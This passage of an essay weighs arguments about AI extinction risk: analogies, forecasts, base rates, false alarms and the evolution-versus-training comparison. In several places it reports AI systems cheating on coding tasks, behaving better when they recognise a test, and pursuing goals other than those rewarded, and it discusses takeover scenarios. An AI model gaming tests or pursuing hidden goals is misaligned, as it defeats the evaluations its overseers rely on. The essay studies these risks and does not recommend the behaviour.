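They illustrate this last difficulty with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates the chance of anything rarer. By their calculation, if the two forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the better one could be expected to have the higher score. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 should be enough, which is still far more than any forecaster will ever answer. We therefore can't use someone's good record on elections to judge whether their 1 per cent for extinction should really be one in a million.

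This is a strong case against treating the survey figures as measurements, but a weaker one for doing nothing. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's earlier name), asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He added that he wasn't sure governments should restrict AI either. A government that rejects the hypothetical safety tests is still acting as if *p* were below 1 in 1,000 or the tests wouldn't work, even if it refuses to estimate *p*.

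Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would harm the people and companies that benefit from them, and they are entitled to a better explanation than somebody's guess. Bans therefore need a stronger justification than measures such as public funding for research, which take much less from any one person.

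### Very small chances of very large losses

The argument from radio is most effective against people who say that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, but that we must act anyway because the loss would be so enormous. Nobody can estimate the probability that aliens will hear our radio signals and attack, and the loss would be just as great, so someone who relies on the size of the loss alone would also have to stop transmitting radio signals.

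The problem gets worse if *L* includes everyone who might ever live. Naudé cites Bostrom's calculation that humanity loses about 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives for every century it delays colonising our part of the universe. If that many lives are at stake, reducing the risk by one part in 10<sup>30</sup> is worth 100 million lives on average, so almost any fear would seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

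Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain that he is lying, and however small a probability you give his story, he can name a larger number of victims. Practical Ethics raises the same difficulty about occultists, who might summon something terrible. It concludes that we need some cut-off for the endless remote possibilities, and that it is hard to choose the cut-off rationally.

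Remote possibilities can also support opposite conclusions. Naudé argues that the danger from alien AI is a reason to develop our own faster. He reports that some scientists think we may meet an expanding alien civilisation within 500 million years. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, the chance that it will arrive in a particular 50 years is one in ten million. That is a very weak reason to give up a 50-year delay if the delay would make our own AI safer. If he multiplied that chance by 10<sup>38</sup> lives, it would look like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but someone worried about our own AI could use the same 10<sup>38</sup> lives to argue for waiting.

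One reply is that the risk from AI is too large for this to be a case of Pascal's mugging. Fire departments attend a fire in roughly one in 400 American homes each year, and it is reasonable to insure against a risk of that size. A 3 per cent chance of extinction this century would justify a great deal of effort even if we counted only people alive today. This reply is sound if the risk really is a few per cent, but it depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses.

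Another reply is to count only the eight billion people now living. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction then amounts to eight expected deaths, which would justify a few precautions but not giving up radio. Many philosophers reject this reply because it gives no weight to future generations.

A fixed cut-off has a different fault, which is that it can miss small risks that add up. Suppose a government ignores every risk below one in a million. A company could run a thousand experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would ignore them all, although their combined risk would be about one in 2,000. The cut-off would have to apply to the combined risk, and somebody would have to decide which experiments to count together.

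The most practical reply is to ask for some evidence behind *p* and to keep spending proportionate. Governments already do this for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often much larger ones occur. A collision that would end civilisation is very unlikely in any given century, but NASA still tracks large asteroids. It also spent about $325 million over several years on a mission that crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit.

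AI falls somewhere between asteroids and aliens in how well we can estimate the risk. It has begun to cause small incidents, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from their number, because a more capable system may fail in ways that earlier ones did not. Requiring companies to report such incidents would cost very little and would at least give forecasters some data.

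## Uncertainty, distance and past false alarms as reasons to wait

Some sceptics accept that superintelligence might become dangerous one day but think it is too early to act. They compare superintelligence to problems too distant to work on, inventions whose effects nobody foresaw, or earlier panics that came to nothing.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the best-known comparison of this kind in 2015, when he led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People may colonise the planet hundreds of years from now, and pollution may then kill many of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*,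 he added that we haven't landed on Mars yet, and that fear of killer AI was distracting policymakers from problems such as job losses. He didn't object to committees studying the danger, but said "I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016).

Russell answered that when to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a solution would take. Suppose it takes 15 years to learn how to control a superintelligence. The work can wait until 2035 if one arrives in 2050, but it should have begun in 2015, the year of Ng's remark, if one arrives in 2030.

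The asteroid is easier to prepare for than AI, because astronomers would know the date of the impact and engineers would know what they had to deflect. In 2015 nobody knew when a superintelligence would arrive or how it would work, so Ng had some reason to doubt that he could do anything useful. But waiting for better information makes sense only if there will still be enough time to act on it.

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a talk, Russell (2017) also rewrites the Mars comparison, likening AI development to a hugely expensive project to settle everyone on Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". Ng's version is reassuring partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. But companies are trying to build machines that outperform people, so Russell's version is closer to the facts. "No plan" is too strong now that those companies employ safety researchers. The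 comparison is too mild in another respect, because the first settlers without air would die at once and everyone else would stay at home, whereas a misaligned AI might work well for years before it did any serious harm.

Other sceptics used a shorter timescale than Ng. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed leading AI researchers and found that most expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that his headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. It asked whether we should ignore catastrophic risks simply because most experts think they are more than 25 years away.

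### Jet engines in 1930

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, compared AI with jet engines in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* quotes him as saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, he said, but engineers eventually made it extremely reliable, and he expected the same to happen with AI.

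In fact the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930. He could have given a partial answer about safety, since engineers already knew from steam turbines that fast, hot blades can break, but he could hardly have foreseen what would go wrong with the first jet airliner, the Comet. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank, pumped water in and out until the metal split, and concluded that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the planes. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand these changes.

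LeCun is right that people learned much of what they know about jet safety by building jets. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he adds that nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic on an untested jet. An editor's note in the same interview points out that the trial and error behind today's safety record killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, investigators could study the wreckage and warn other airlines. If a superintelligence took control of the world, there might be nobody able to do either. AI is also harder to test than an aircraft, because some AI models behave better when they recognise a test.

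LeCun also tells TIME that he would make AI safe by hard-wiring objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thinks designing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws. Whether or not this plan would work, he has proposed it for a machine that he says nobody yet knows how to design, so safety research can evidently begin before the machine is invented.

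### Forecasts in late 2026

The strength of the argument from distance depends on how far off advanced AI is, and forecasts have shortened a great deal since 2015. They are hard to compare because forecasters predict different milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the same milestone in *Quickly, There's No Time*. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports a forecast by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

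The slowest of these forecasts comes from LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, LEAP's demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform experts in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human would cost. None of these milestones is superintelligence, although automated researchers could bring it closer.

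| Forecaster | When made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat less than a 50 per cent chance in 2027 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| LEAP panel, in Lee | April and May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

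Forecasts of fast AI progress changed quickly during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast in response. Christiano also expects very rapid progress and, according to Mowshowitz, sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until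 alignment and security are much better.

The slow view relies on other evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete overstates AI's ability, because the tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies show much shorter tasks. The length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than fast forecasters had predicted. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, while the fast forecasters changed their minds because of an estimate about Anthropic, so both views could be right about the companies they describe.

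Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate than those who expected slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little, AI experts had come closer but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. But 18 months of progress can't show whether the pace will continue. Hassabis himself has said that AI still can't learn continuously from experience, and that its memory and reasoning are unreliable. The annual State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to score the prediction.

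Even the LEAP panel's median is only 24 years away, so Ng's comparison no longer works with his forecast of hundreds of years. Someone who finds Naam convincing could still reasonably postpone measures that take a year or two, but relying on a slow forecast for everything would be a gamble. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Russell's comparison with people driving towards a cliff who expect to run out of petrol before they reach it. Mowshowitz wants plans that would work if superintelligence came in 2027 and would not fail if it came later.

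### Radical uncertainty and the alien starship

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes they would bring, and that we can't foresee the results of AI either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He doesn't claim that advanced AI is far away, but he particularly distrusts long arguments for doom. He thinks that because it is easier to describe how everything falls apart than how it holds together, people who keep arguing become more pessimistic and begin to believe that they can predict the future.

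Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane with so little idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. American dominance and slow technological change made life unusually stable for decades, and he thinks that period is ending with or without AI. People who gave up AI would still face an uncertain future, but without its benefits, which might include help with other threats to human survival. If America waited, China might build the technology instead. Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it, but he opposes halting or slowing AI. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) also wants people who are worried about AI to make a more convincing case before they reduce freedom and give the state more power.

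Scott Alexander replied with the starship analogy mentioned earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but it would be strange to conclude they were nothing to worry about.

Alexander wasn't sure what Cowen's argument was, so he tried several reconstructions. In one, extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. If there are a hundred such stories and we die in only one of them, the risk seems to be 1 per cent. But anyone could halve that figure by making up another hundred harmless stories, so we can't work out the probability by counting stories.

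In another reconstruction, a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied this.

He goes too far when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. A person with no idea what AI will do would then give 50 per cent each to extinction, a golden age and little change, although at most one of these can happen. His own estimate of extinction risk was 33 per cent, which he says he reached by thinking about the question at length.

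The starship analogy shows that ignorance is no reason to feel safe. But the starship, like Hawking's aliens, arrives whatever people do, so the analogy doesn't answer Cowen's claim that stopping AI would also be risky. That claim depends on his beliefs that countries can't slow down together and that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. If nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, though, he can't foresee that the good will outweigh the bad.

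### The low base rate of extinction

The remaining version of the argument is harder to dismiss. It says that things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so we should keep our estimate of the risk very low until strong evidence changes it. This relies on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and have not died out in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of opportunities, then divides the first by the second. The result is 1/3,002, or about one in 3,000 per century.

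By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the odds of a danger by how much more likely we would be to see that evidence if the danger were real than if it weren't. To raise the risk from one in 3,000 to 1 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 30 times as likely if AI were going to kill everyone as if it weren't. To reach 10 per cent, it would have to be more than 300 times as likely. The attack on Hugging Face probably isn't such strong evidence, because it could easily have happened in a world where people learn from such accidents and survive. But evidence only three times as likely would raise the risk to about one in 1,000, the level at which the hypothetical safety tests discussed earlier break even.

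The starting figure is questionable because, for nearly all of those 3,000 centuries, people had no technology that could have killed everyone. Their survival is evidence mainly about the risk from volcanoes, asteroids and diseases. If we count only the century or so since people acquired such technology, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance of extinction in the next century.

Alexander makes a similar point with different counts. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming began has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. About a dozen times, he says, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The second count is doubtful, because some of these species lived in the same region for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows whether the newer one killed off the older. Alexander doesn't endorse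 either figure. He wants anyone who appeals to a base rate to explain why it is the right one, and says Cowen has not.

### Coffee and other false alarms

Another argument for waiting is that people have always feared new things and have usually been wrong. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 says that LeCun compared fears of AI with fears of coffee. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered coffeehouses to close, where he thought people spread rumours against his government, but protests made him withdraw the order within days. Ng also likes this kind of argument, and in his 2023 newsletter *Existential Risk?* he recommends a website that collects old panics about elevators causing brain fever and recorded sound harming babies. He also promises to keep an open mind, because scientists he respects are worried about AI.

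On Astral Codex Ten in 2024, Alexander objected that one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody knew. He compares the coffee argument to saying that because someone was once wrong about whether halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish. A longer list of failed warnings doesn't help if the person compiling it looked only for failures. Someone could make an equally long list of cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco and OxyContin.

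Alexander finds the same fault in an argument on his own side. Russell notes in his slides that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Alexander had enjoyed this as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But he argues that Rutherford's mistake shows only that experts can be wrong, and that some things they call impossible, such as perpetual motion machines, really are.

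The warning about coffee wasn't clearly false, since coffeehouses did help people to organise revolutions. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before a crowd stormed the Bastille. algon33 finds that many mocked predictions came partly true. For example, machines did put textile workers out of work. He still thinks the benefits outweighed the harms in most cases, but says people in the past might have disagreed.

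Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful argument from false alarms. It accepts that each prediction needs its own evaluation, but argues that there must be some common pattern, because so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation and have spread the idea in such similar ways. Such a pattern could explain why a fear becomes popular, but it wouldn't show whether the fear is justified, because true warnings also spread.

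### What a fair count would need

To find out how reliable warnings are, a historian would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out, perhaps by sampling old newspapers and scientific journals. Each warning would need to be specific enough to score. "Coffeehouses will shelter rebels" and "coffeehouses will destroy society" would have to count separately, because only the first came true. The historian would also need to include inventions that nobody warned about, for comparison.

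| | Serious harm followed | Little harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **People warned of the harm** | Leaded petrol, which a Yale physiologist opposed in 1925 | Elevators and brain fever |
| **Nobody warned of it at first** | Refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer | The paper clip |

Some warnings fit none of these categories because people acted on them. Readers of Astral Codex Ten mention the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs, little went wrong, and many people now remember the warning as a false alarm. The repairs may not fully explain why so little went wrong, since one reader recalls that many small businesses made none and also had few problems. A historian judging the warning would have to estimate what would have happened without the repairs.

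Some warnings are also too recent to judge. Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, cites a committee of atomic scientists led by Einstein, which warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". They haven't so far, but several countries still have them. A count of warnings about the end of the world can never include a correct one, because no one would survive to count it. This applies to Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, which sets AI warnings beside a list of more than 200 dates on which people expected the world to end.

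Alexander knows of no one who has made a fair count of past warnings and suspects it may be impossible. Even if a count showed that most warnings were false, that might not justify ignoring them. Suppose people warned about 100 of 1,000 inventions, and 10 of those 100 did serious harm, compared with 9 of the other 900. Then 90 per cent of the warnings would be false, but an invention that drew a warning would be ten times as likely to do serious harm as one that didn't.

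## How much weight an analogy can bear

Both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of choosing convenient comparisons. In a 2024 post, Matthew Barnett objected to most of the analogies used by people worried about AI, and asked why a chimpanzee was a better model for AI than a golden retriever.

### Barnett's case against analogies

Barnett collected ten examples. In one, predicting an AI is like predicting an octopus when people have never seen one and can study only its ancestor, a sea snail. In others, AI is like an engineered virus, a corporation such as Coca-Cola, or a creature that programmers summon with a spell. These can't all be good models of the same thing, since a corporation can make plans and a virus can't.

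Barnett mainly objects that people treat analogies as arguments, although analogies show almost nothing about how real AI systems work. A speaker may mention the octopus only to say that AI is hard to predict, but Barnett thinks the audience forms a detailed and false picture of what AI will be like.

He also thinks people choose analogies for the feelings they produce. People who worry about AI are quick to explain why it isn't like a toaster or Google Maps, and he wants them to examine their own comparisons just as critically. As far as he can remember, he gets much more criticism on LessWrong for comparing AI with domesticated animals than he would for comparing it with aliens, even though we have no experience of aliens.

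Barnett would still use an analogy to explain a concept or to show that something is possible. For claims about what is likely, he wants people to argue directly from evidence about AI systems and from explicit models of how they work.

### Whether anyone can do without them

Barnett also described the future he expects, in which AI systems will be "born directly into our society", share many of our concepts and befriend hundreds of millions of people. One reader complained that this was an analogy too, because it made AI systems sound like children. Plenty of contact with people is reassuring in a child, but it would have sounded alarming if the passage had begun with incomprehensible aliens that had studied how to manipulate people. Barnett answered that the passage was in a separate section and was meant to be evocative, not to present an argument, and he added a paragraph to the post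 to make this clearer. That is a fair defence, but the reader's broader point was that an open analogy is easier to criticise than a hidden one because everyone can see what the comparison is.

Barnett called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Another reader doubted that this was so different from an analogy. Extrapolating means assuming that future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter, so today's systems are the source of the analogy and tomorrow's are the target. Today's systems are a much closer source than aliens, but that closeness can also make people overconfident. Someone who compares AI with today's chatbots may assume that whatever has kept chatbots fairly safe will go on working, whereas someone who compares it with aliens knows that they know nothing about aliens. Barnett replied that "alien" brings to mind something quite specific,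 often a Hollywood species bent on extermination, though neither of them had any data on what people actually imagine.

Discouraging analogies would also have a downside. If people have to justify every analogy, they will mostly stop using them, and nobody will notice the good ideas that are lost. Under a rule against analogies, Schaumann would have had to ignore the curved tail that led him to suspect that meperidine shared morphine's effects.

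Many disputes about analogies focus on differences that don't affect the conclusion. One physics textbook compares electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and it isn't a good objection that fields aren't made of string. Similarly, "AI isn't a chimpanzee" is an objection only if the speaker's conclusion depends on something that chimpanzees have and AI lacks.

An analogy can also help people decide what to check. Some people say that aligning an AI is like steering a rocket. Engineers need certain things to control a rocket, such as a target they can specify and a way to measure how far off course they are, and the comparison is a reason to check whether AI developers have those things. It is worthless as proof that alignment is hard, because nobody knows whether steering an object through space has much to do with steering a mind.

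### Reference classes

As a compromise, one of Barnett's readers proposed treating analogies as weak evidence, which a causal model or a reference class overrides. The reader added that analogies and reference classes differ in degree. A set of past cases is a good reference class to the extent that people agree it is the right one. If one person proposes past inventions, another proposes past human species, and they keep trading alternatives, they are only exchanging analogies with numbers attached, which forecasters call reference class tennis.

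Even if people agreed on a reference class for AI, they would still have to decide what to count within it. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, treats AI as a newly superintelligent species and looks at how much of the world's resources humans came to control when they were the new species. He considers several measures, including the share of land that people use, their share of animal biomass and the average decline in wildlife populations. The resulting estimates range from about one in 13 billion to 50 per cent.

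This reference class is too uncertain to override anything. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the answer depends on the kind of average. The weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99 per cent, while the weighted geometric mean is 0.0141 per cent, or about one in 7,000. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates, so the largest ones dominate it, whereas the geometric mean multiplies them, so a single tiny estimate can make it much smaller. For the two extremes alone, the arithmetic mean is 25 per cent and the geometric mean is about one in 160,000.

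### The charge that "AI is different"

Sceptics have their own complaint about selective comparison, which is that people who fear AI reject any precedent that would reassure them. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, gives three examples:

| Reassuring precedent | Why worried people say AI is different |
|---|---|
| Rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years | Enslaved people had human goals and limited power, but a superintelligence would be stranger and more capable |
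| Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal | With enough intelligence, a system would find something to maximise and ways round any obstacle |
| AI systems don't yet improve themselves, and a shortage of computing power holds progress back | A cleverer system would get round limits that look fixed to us |

In each case the answer refers to a future system, which the person arguing can assume is as powerful as necessary. AgentMa calls this "disanalogy on demand". No observation of today's systems could refute such an answer, and AgentMa thinks this explains why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

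Some of these differences are more convincing than others. Rulers controlled enslaved people through hunger, pain and threats to their families, and a computer program has no body or children. This difference is specific and bears on why the rulers succeeded. The precedent is also less reassuring than it looks, since the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and had founded Haiti by 1804. By contrast, the claim that a cleverer system would get round a shortage of computing power comes with no explanation of how, and someone could say the same about any limit.

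Evidence can also test the premise, at least partly. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no sign of improving themselves. METR later guessed that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. That is only a guess, and AI that speeds up human researchers is not yet improving itself unaided, but observations of this kind could gradually settle the third example.

AgentMa also argues that people are bad at prediction. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists disagree about how much the internet added to national income. If people can't explain the past with all that information, they should do even worse at predicting an unprecedented machine by reasoning alone.

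Luci, an autonomous AI agent that admitted having a stake in the matter, replied in the comments on *But AI is Different* that the argument works just as well against sceptics. If nobody can be confident that AI is different, they can't be confident that it belongs with coerced populations or past panics either. Luci concluded that this much uncertainty favours caution because the stakes are so unequal. Luci is right that the argument also applies to sceptics, but the case for caution needs more support. A precaution is worth taking only if it would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and that is uncertain too.

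Vivek S, another commenter, thinks that some questions have no useful historical data. The spread of earlier technologies is a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI. But it would be odd to argue that AI won't take over all mental work because electricity and television didn't, since neither could have. For questions like how likely humans are to lose control, Vivek S sees no good alternative to conceptual reasoning, and accepts that it is easy to be deeply confused in either direction. The lack of an alternative justifies using conceptual reasoning, but its answers should have very wide margins of error.

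### Evolution and the goals of trained systems

The analogy between AI training and natural selection is a good test of all this, because people on both sides have argued about it in terms of causes. The argument goes as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants.
2. It produced humans who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and who often use contraception.
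3. Developers likewise train an AI system by favouring whatever performs well.
4. So training may produce a system that wants something other than what its developers rewarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained it on Clearer Thinking using junk food. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, because the only sugary and fatty foods around were good for them. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people wanted and what had been good for them into a large one. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way.

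The book goes well beyond the "may" in the fourth line. It claims that the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict and are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. One species is very little evidence for that claim about likelihood.

The conclusions we can draw from human evolution depend on why humans ended up with goals other than genetic fitness. For almost all of human history, nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could hardly have made people want it. It could only make them want things that usually went with it, like sugar and sex. A language model can already describe its developers' goals well, so training could in principle give it those goals. But a system can understand a goal without adopting it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

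The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection adjusts only genes, which build a brain that then learns from scratch. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the system itself. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years of a human generation. Natural selection makes one update in that time, and most of what the person has learned is lost at death.

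If Pope is right, the junk food example compares two separate training runs. People who overeat today have brains that have been learning from supermarket food since childhood, while their ancestors' brains learned on the savannah. The comparison therefore can't show what happens when a single trained system meets new circumstances.

Pope's title refers to a second use of the analogy. Some people expect AI to make a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in ability that developers' methods of control would not keep up with, much as human ability leapt ahead of biological evolution. Pope thinks humans made that leap because culture allowed them to pass on what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. AI developers don't throw away a system's learning after every step, so they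 have no comparable waste to eliminate. He compares the worry to a car company that studies a rival, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can learn from this only that they shouldn't use landmines. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast by helping with AI research, but this would be a different process, which people can experiment on now.

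One critic replied that Pope's standard would rule out most reference classes, because people understand the mechanisms behind many past events and those mechanisms rarely apply exactly to AI. But the standard is close to Hesse and Bartha's requirement that the target of any analogy share the cause. The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe that cause. Pope describes it in detail, as a slow process that builds fast learners and then discards them. Defenders of the analogy describe it more generally, as choosing something by its results without being able to choose its motives, and training does fit that description.

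A participant in *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a discussion on LessWrong, defends the general claim that if developers reward a system for achieving something, it won't necessarily have that as its goal or even know what they were rewarding. The participant says evolution is a perfectly good example of this, but others would work too. A commenter there adds that evolution may become a better comparison if future systems do more of their own learning, because training would then shape a learner, as genes do. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the dispute, gives another reason to keep coming back to evolution: no other process of this kind has ever produced general intelligence.

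Other people prefer to compare training with animal breeding or human learning. Each resembles training in one respect and differs from it in another.

| Process | What it changes | What decides which behaviour to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, which build a brain that learns for itself | Survival and reproduction |
| Selective breeding | Genes | The breeder |
| Human learning | Connections in the brain | Inborn drives, along with praise and punishment from other people |
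| AI training | The numbers that make up the system | The developer |

Breeders and AI developers can both choose what to reward, but only developers can directly change what a mind has learned. Natural selection can do neither, so it is the least like AI training. It is therefore a poor guide to how often training goes wrong, although it still shows that a process of this general type can produce unintended goals.

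### More metaphor than argument?

Barnett returned to the subject after the book came out, this time with two colleagues from Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe the book's case as "more of an extended metaphor than an argument". They looked for evidence in the chapter on why training produces misaligned AI and found about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but almost no research on real systems.

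The book's online appendix lists real incidents, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his colleagues answer that cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so these incidents count against the theory that AI systems have alien drives. This may not be very reassuring because, as one reader remarked, a selfish human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous.

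Some writers prefer to compare training with upbringing. On this view, if a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can safely predict that the child will come to think so too. But medieval Italian bankers, who grew up with the Church's teaching that such lending was usury, learned both the rule and how to get round it, by disguising the interest as a charge for changing currency.

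Barnett and colleagues also argue that training is more precise than natural selection because it can adjust every number in a network. A reader replied that developers have this precision only in principle. In practice, they choose a way of scoring the output and apply a standard rule for updating the numbers. The instructions for this would easily fit into DNA. This is a good point about the rule, but developers apply the rule to trillions of words of human writing, which contain far more information about what people value than our ancestors got from survival and reproduction.

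Other readers thought it unfair to ask for evidence at all, because the worst behaviour might appear only in systems capable enough to carry it out. The essay already partly answers this objection, since it requires only a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not an example of a hostile superintelligence. That demand is reasonable, but harder to meet without invented examples than the essay suggests. The essay criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI systems to growing dragons because dragons don't exist, yet it uses imagined generations of genetically enhanced humans to argue that developers could correct their mistakes as they go.

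Experiments on real systems can replace some of these analogies. One reader of the essay described a 1998 program that rode a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The mistake there was in the reward. The evolution analogy is about a different failure, in which the reward is fine but the system learns to pursue something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this second failure in 2022 with a simple video game. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

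This small experiment supports the fourth line of the argument better than evolution does, because it was done on the kind of system in question. It still doesn't show how often the same thing will happen in a large language model. A participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says that someone who knew nothing about deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better to compare it with evolution than with a car or a rock. But the participant thinks even a little knowledge of deep learning "screens off" the analogy, meaning that the analogy then adds nothing. Similarly, once researchers had tested meperidine on people, they could learn nothing more about whether the drug relieved pain from the shape of a mouse's tail.

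### Adding up weak evidence

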